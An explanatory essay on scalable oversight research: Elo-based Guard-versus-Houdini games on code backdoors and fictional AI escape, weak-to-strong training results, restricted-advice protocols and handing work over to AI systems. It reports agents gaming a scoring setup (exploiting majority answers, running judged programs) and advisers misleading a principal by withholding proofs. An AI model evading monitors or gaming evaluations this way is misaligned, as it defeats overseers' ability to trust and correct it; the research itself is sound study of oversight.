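Each step in overseeing AI can fail, so its chance of success matters, whereas a mathematical induction can have any number of steps because each one is certain. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) estimates the chance that a step succeeds using games between a Guard, a model that acts as the overseer, and a Houdini, a model that tries to defeat the oversight.

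They measured skill with Elo ratings. If the Guard's rating is E_G and the Houdini's is E_H, the Guard wins with probability

1 / (1 + 10^((E_H − E_G)/400))

Players with equal ratings each win half the time. A Guard 100 points behind wins 36% of games. At 400 points behind, the formula gives 1/11, or about 9%.

Each model had a general rating from Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of chatbots, and separate ratings as Guard and Houdini in each game. A 400-point gap in general rating can correspond to a larger or smaller gap in a particular game. Engels and colleagues expected a model's rating in a game to stay flat until the model was capable enough to play, then rise steadily with general ability, and finally level off. They found this pattern in a game in which players take turns adding between one and four to a count, and the first to reach 21 wins. Ratings in that game level off because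 more intelligence doesn't help once a model has worked out the winning strategy.

They then used four games that resemble real oversight. The last column of the table gives their estimates of the overseer's chance of success when the system to be overseen is 400 points ahead in general ability, with the best number of steps for each game.

| Game | The Guard's job | Who gains from greater general ability | Success at 400 points |
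|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | As five villagers, find the one player who is secretly working against them | Both, but the Guard gains more | 13.5% |
| Debate | Judge which of two debaters is right | The Guard | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Notice a hidden fault in a program | Both, but the Houdini gains more | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI system from escaping from a fictional company | Mostly the Guard | 9.4% |

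Debate's success rate of 51.7% is far higher than the others', but it is barely above the 50% a judge would get by picking a side at random.

Some details of the games are more encouraging. In Backdoor Code, the Houdini had to alter a program so that it still passed its usual tests but gave a wrong answer to one chosen input. The Guard then judged the program five times and took a majority vote. More capable Houdinis won more often because they more often wrote a working backdoor, but their working backdoors were no harder to notice than those of weaker models. In Wargames, the AI system and its monitor each proposed five actions a month for five months, and a third model narrated the results and decided whether the system had escaped. More capable systems used much the same strategies as weaker ones and escaped about as often.

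These games differ greatly from real oversight. People can often spot the backdoors easily, and a model that role-plays an escape might not be able to carry one out. Engels and colleagues also told the models to deceive, whereas a real schemer would have learned to do so in training. The models' general ratings ran from 1103 to 1377, a range of only 274 points, so the estimates for a 400-point gap assume that the trends continue beyond what the experiments covered. The four percentages are therefore better evidence that success depends heavily on the task than of the actual risk in any one task.

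### A few large steps or many small ones

Smaller steps are individually safer, but a developer needs more of them. If one failed step ruins the whole process and the steps are independent, the overall chance of success is the product of their separate chances. Ten steps that each succeed 95% of the time give

0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60

For the whole sequence of ten steps to succeed 95% of the time, each step would have to succeed about 99.5% of the time. One larger step could replace two of the 95% steps without lowering the overall success rate if it succeeded at least 90.25% (0.95²) of the time.

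Engels and colleagues combined this product with the Elo formula. In their model of "nested scalable oversight", a trusted model oversees a somewhat stronger one, which becomes the trusted overseer in the next step. Suppose that each extra point of general ability adds one point to a model's rating both as Guard and as Houdini. Let D be the total gap in general ability and n the number of equal steps. Let b be the Guard's head start, meaning its lead in the game over a Houdini with the same general ability. Their formula for the overall chance of success is then equivalent to

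[1 + 10^((D/n − b)/400)]^(−n)

The table applies this to a total gap of 400 points.

| Steps | No head start | 400-point head start | 800-point head start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.1% | 50.0% | 90.9% |
| 2 | 5.8% | 57.7% | 94.0% |
| 4 | 1.7% | 52.0% | 93.2% |
| 10 | 0.03% | 30.6% | 88.2% |

Dividing a capability gap into small steps helps only if the task gives the overseer a head start, and even then a developer can take too many steps. Without a head start, oversight succeeds only about half the time even on a tiny step, so adding steps makes failure nearly certain. Engels and colleagues proved that one step is best in this case. With a very large head start, the best number of steps for a gap of D points approaches D × ln(10)/400, which is about 2 for a gap of 400 points and 23 for a gap of 4,000.

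In IDA, amplification is supposed to provide the head start, because H with many copies of A[n] should be a better overseer than A[n] alone. Nobody has measured how many points such a group would gain in these games, and copies with the same blind spots would gain less than you would expect from their number.

The formula also treats the steps as independent, but a Houdini that gets past its Guard becomes the next Guard and could then help an even stronger system past the following check. But a later overseer might discover an earlier failure in time to correct it. Engels and colleagues accept that links between steps could make errors better or worse.

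They also considered what happens if a developer has to repeat the whole process for new systems. Suppose each repetition has a 5% chance of permanent loss of control. The developer's chance of still being in control falls below half after 14 repetitions, or three and a half years at one every three months. A risk that looks tolerable for one system may therefore be too high to take repeatedly.

### Students that outperform their teachers

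An overseer who is less capable than her assistant will sometimes train it on wrong answers. If the assistant learned to reproduce her mistakes, it could never get far past her level. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied this problem at OpenAI by using small language models to train large ones. They trained a small model, the supervisor, on correct answers to a task. They then trained a large model, the student, on the supervisor's answers, including the wrong ones. To find out how well the large model could have done, they trained another copy of it on correct answers. The share of the gap that the student recovers is

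(student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

where each term is a score on the task and the ceiling is the score of the copy trained on correct answers. If the supervisor scores 60%, the ceiling is 80% and the student scores 70%, the student has recovered half the gap.

The students almost always did better than their supervisors. When a model at about the level of GPT-2 trained GPT-4 on language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap. Burns and colleagues raised this to nearly 80% by changing the loss to encourage the student to keep its own confident answers when they conflicted with the supervisor's. Students usually recovered only about 10% of the gap when they were trained to predict which of two chatbot replies people would prefer, although this is the task most like judging a personal assistant's work.

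A large student model can outperform its teacher because it has already learned much of what it needs from its original training on text, so the teacher's answers only have to show it which task to do. But a student trained for too long also learns the teacher's mistakes. When the student was much more capable than the teacher, its real accuracy often rose and then fell, even within the first pass through the training examples. Stopping at the best point would have recovered another 15 percentage points of the performance gap on language tasks, but the researchers needed the correct answers to find that point.

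Burns and colleagues also tested small steps directly by having a small model train a slightly larger one, which trained a larger one still, with two intermediate models before the final student. This clearly helped with chess puzzles, where students had recovered a smaller share of the gap when it was wider. It helped only a little with language tasks and not at all with predicting preferences, where a wider gap had not reduced the share recovered.

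They gave two reasons why training a superhuman system under human oversight might be harder than training GPT-4 under a small model's. GPT-4 had already seen good answers to its tasks in text written by capable humans, but no such text exists for superhuman work. Human text would also teach a future system a great deal about how people think and make mistakes, so it might imitate a human overseer's errors more easily than GPT-4 imitated a small model's.

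EleutherAI, an open-model research group, repeated the basic experiment with a small Qwen model as the supervisor and Llama 3 8B as the student. The student beat the supervisor on all 21 datasets where there was room to improve. Most attempts to increase the gain failed, including training a fresh student on the first student's answers. The modified loss helped on 16 datasets, which was not enough to rule out chance. EleutherAI noted that even when a student learns the right thing from a weak supervisor, someone has to confirm it with a signal more reliable than ordinary human supervision.

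### Recovering nearly all of the gap

By 2026, AI agents had found methods that recovered almost the whole gap in one setting. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave the problem to nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6, which ran their own experiments and shared their findings. The supervisor had half a billion parameters and the student had 4 billion, and the task was again to predict which chatbot replies people prefer. Two of the researchers had spent seven days tuning earlier methods and recovered 23% of the gap. The agents recovered 97% in five days, for about $18,000.

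One of their methods, which recovered 93%, first searched the student's internal activity for a pattern that stayed consistent when the two replies were swapped. It then gave more weight to training examples where this pattern agreed with the supervisor, so the student's existing knowledge affected how much each of the supervisor's answers counted in training.

The agents could submit predictions as often as they liked to a server that scored them against the correct answers, an advantage that an overseer of superhuman systems would lack. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) also describes agents that cheated. One noticed that the most common answer to a maths problem was usually right, so it ignored the supervisor and told the student to choose that answer. Another ran the programs it was supposed to judge and read off the results. The researchers caught and disqualified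 these entries.

New tasks are a better test of the methods because the agents had not used those tasks to develop them. The best method recovered 94% of the gap in mathematics and 47% in coding. The second-best recovered 75% in mathematics but made the student worse at coding. When Wen and colleagues tried one of the agents' leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4, with Anthropic's own training system, the gain was only half a point, too small to distinguish from noise. They suspected they had not drawn out the model's knowledge well enough, and they had tried only one idea.

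Another approach is to discard the supervisor's doubtful answers. In *Trust Functions*, Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) trained a small network to estimate from the supervisor's internal activity whether each answer was right. They trained this network on one set of questions with known answers, used it to filter the supervisor's answers to other sets, and trained the student on the answers it rated most likely to be right. On a test of general knowledge, the supervisor scored 52.6% and the student scored 87.1%, compared with 87.0% for a student trained on correct answers.

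Uzunoğlu and colleagues measured recovery from the student's score before training, which was 79.4%. On that scale, the filtered answers recovered 101% of the possible gain, and randomly chosen answers recovered 87%. By Burns and colleagues' measure, the student would have recovered 78% of the gap before training, so a high share on that measure can partly reflect what the student could already do.

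Uzunoğlu and colleagues also used the filter in a chain, in which each trained student taught the next. The gains built up along the chain, which did better than having the weak model teach the larger students directly. This supports Christiano's idea that using intermediate models can help, at least when something removes errors along the way. But the filter worked less well when the format changed, for example from multiple-choice questions to chess puzzles. Someone must also supply correct answers for at least one similar task.

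Training some abilities may not require a supervisor. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) describes a method that chooses a set of a model's own answers that fit together well, then trains the model on them. On three tasks, this matched training on correct answers and beat training on answers from paid human raters. On average, an assistant trained this way matched one trained with high-quality human labels, although it did better at chat and safety and worse at mathematics and coding.

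Other work shows where weak supervision can fail. *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proves, in a mathematical model, that a student with suitable earlier training improves at first and then stops at a limit set by the supervisor's bias. A consistent mistake by the overseer can therefore hold back even a very capable assistant. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues, 2025) found that students often did worse than their supervisors when test cases differed from the training data. This failure matters more for a personal assistant, which would often get unfamiliar requests, than for a model that answers one kind of test question. The paper's remedy is to use several supervisors and learn which ones to rely on.

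All of these experiments measure ability, but an overseer also needs to know what the assistant is trying to do. If it rejects her judgement about a contract, it may have noticed something she missed, or it may prefer a result she would not want. Both look like disagreement to her, and a method that encourages the assistant to trust itself could strengthen either tendency.

### Restricted advice from a slightly smarter adviser

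An overseer could also restrict how a more capable system may influence her. In 2025, Wyeth and the alignment researcher Abram Demski proposed a method in which a "principal", such as a careful person whose values we accept, consults an adviser slightly smarter than she is. She follows a protocol that specifies which advice to seek and how to use it. The developer records what the pair does and trains a clone to do the same. The clone then becomes the principal and consults a new adviser slightly smarter than itself.

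The method resembles IDA but uses restricted advice in place of amplification. The extra ability comes from ordinary AI training instead of copies of a trusted model, so the principal has no reason to trust the adviser. Wyeth and Demski said most of the plan could also work without cloning, but with a greater loss of capability.

In the strictest version, the adviser may only try to prove mathematical statements that the principal has chosen. A computer program checks each proof, and she learns only whether the adviser succeeded. The adviser can't include a persuasive argument in its answer, but it can still mislead her by choosing which proofs to withhold.

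A simple gamble shows how the principal could protect herself. She can take a sure $6 or let someone draw one of ten numbers at random. Each number is the output of a one-way function applied to a secret input, so she can check an input she is given but can't work it out herself. The gamble pays $10 if the third binary digit of the drawn number's secret input is 1, and nothing if it is 0. With no other information, she expects half the numbers to win, so the gamble is worth $5 and she should take the $6.

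Now suppose the adviser reveals seven of the inputs and all seven win. Even if the other three lose, the gamble is worth 0.7 × $10, or $7, so she should accept it.

If the adviser reveals only five winning inputs, a simple calculation treats the other five numbers as random:

0.5 × $10 + 0.5 × 0.5 × $10 = $7.50

But the adviser may have worked out all ten inputs and hidden the losing ones. In the worst case the gamble is worth only $5, so a cautious principal takes the $6.

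Finally, suppose the five hidden inputs belong to a different one-way function, which she has strong reasons to think the adviser can't reverse. The adviser then doesn't know whether those inputs lose, so it can't have hidden them for that reason. The value of $7.50 is correct, and she should accept the gamble. She can safely use the same five pieces of advice here because she knows something the adviser can't do.

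This is why Wyeth wanted the adviser to be only slightly smarter than the principal. She can be less pessimistic when she knows there are limits to what it could have worked out. The first adviser could also help her prepare for the second, for instance by finding security flaws in the software that will carry their messages. She couldn't simply ask the first to prove that some kind of advice from the second is safe to take, because the second could have supplied that proof itself.

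Byrnes raised several objections. A developer who holds each adviser back gives up a lot of ability compared with one who trains the most capable system at once. An adviser that keeps learning may also outgrow its limit. A developer can't test in advance how good it will be at breaking into computers after months of study, so a small initial gap may grow. The advisers might also share a bad aim and work together to manipulate the principal. Wyeth thought shared aims unlikely because the advisers would come from separate training runs, though he agreed that they might coordinate. Wyeth put the chance of catastrophic failure at about 25% even if a developer did everything right, but he thought the failure would probably come near human level, where people might recover.

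Wyeth later doubted that this could work as a practical plan. Its safety depends on limiting how much computation the adviser can do, but a language model does an enormous amount of computation during its original training and may store the results along with its knowledge. In the gamble, the adviser might have learned how to reverse the second function before meeting the principal. Limiting its time to answer would then reveal little about what it knows. Wyeth said that solving this would require a strong theory of how earlier training affects what a model can do later. He still thought the proposal could help theoretical research, because it turns part of alignment into a more precise problem.

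### Handing over at the lowest sufficient level

At some point, people may no longer be able to judge the work well enough to oversee the next step. Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* considers when people should let AI systems take over almost all the work of building aligned successors, managing outside risks and making strategic decisions. It recommends handing over this work when the systems are only slightly more capable than the work requires.

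Weaker systems are less likely to scheme, and their work is easier to oversee. They would also find it harder to seize power if something went wrong. People could train and use them under tight controls for a while before relying on them completely.

A developer might still prefer a more capable system because it would finish sooner. Redwood Research expects the difference to matter little, because systems at the level of the best human experts might already work more than 30 times as fast as people. Suppose people need three months to make sure a handover is safe, and the work afterwards would take them 20 months. AI systems 20 times as fast would finish that work in one month, for a total of four months. Systems 500 times as fast would cut the total to just over three months. The systems that people hand over to first could also spend their extra time studying whether to hand over to stronger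 ones, even if people couldn't check that analysis.

This plan extends Christiano's induction beyond the point where people take part in each step. The first systems don't have to be perfect if they are aligned and wise enough to make their successors more so. Redwood Research calls this starting range the "Basin of Good Deference" and is fairly confident that something like it exists, but unsure how hard it would be to reach. If the systems start well, Redwood thinks the chance that they could manage the risks is probably above 90%, even with only about a month's lead over outside threats. But the plan mostly assumes that developers have already dealt with scheming, one of the main reasons to worry about the first step.

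The minimum level may also be high. The work includes areas with little data, so the systems might need to learn from a few examples as efficiently as the best human experts do. Systems that could do that might also train on far more experience than a person gets in a lifetime, and quickly become much more capable than any human. Redwood Research tentatively thinks the work doesn't require such efficient learning. If it does, the first system good enough to hand the work to could already be far more capable than the people who have to decide whether to trust it.
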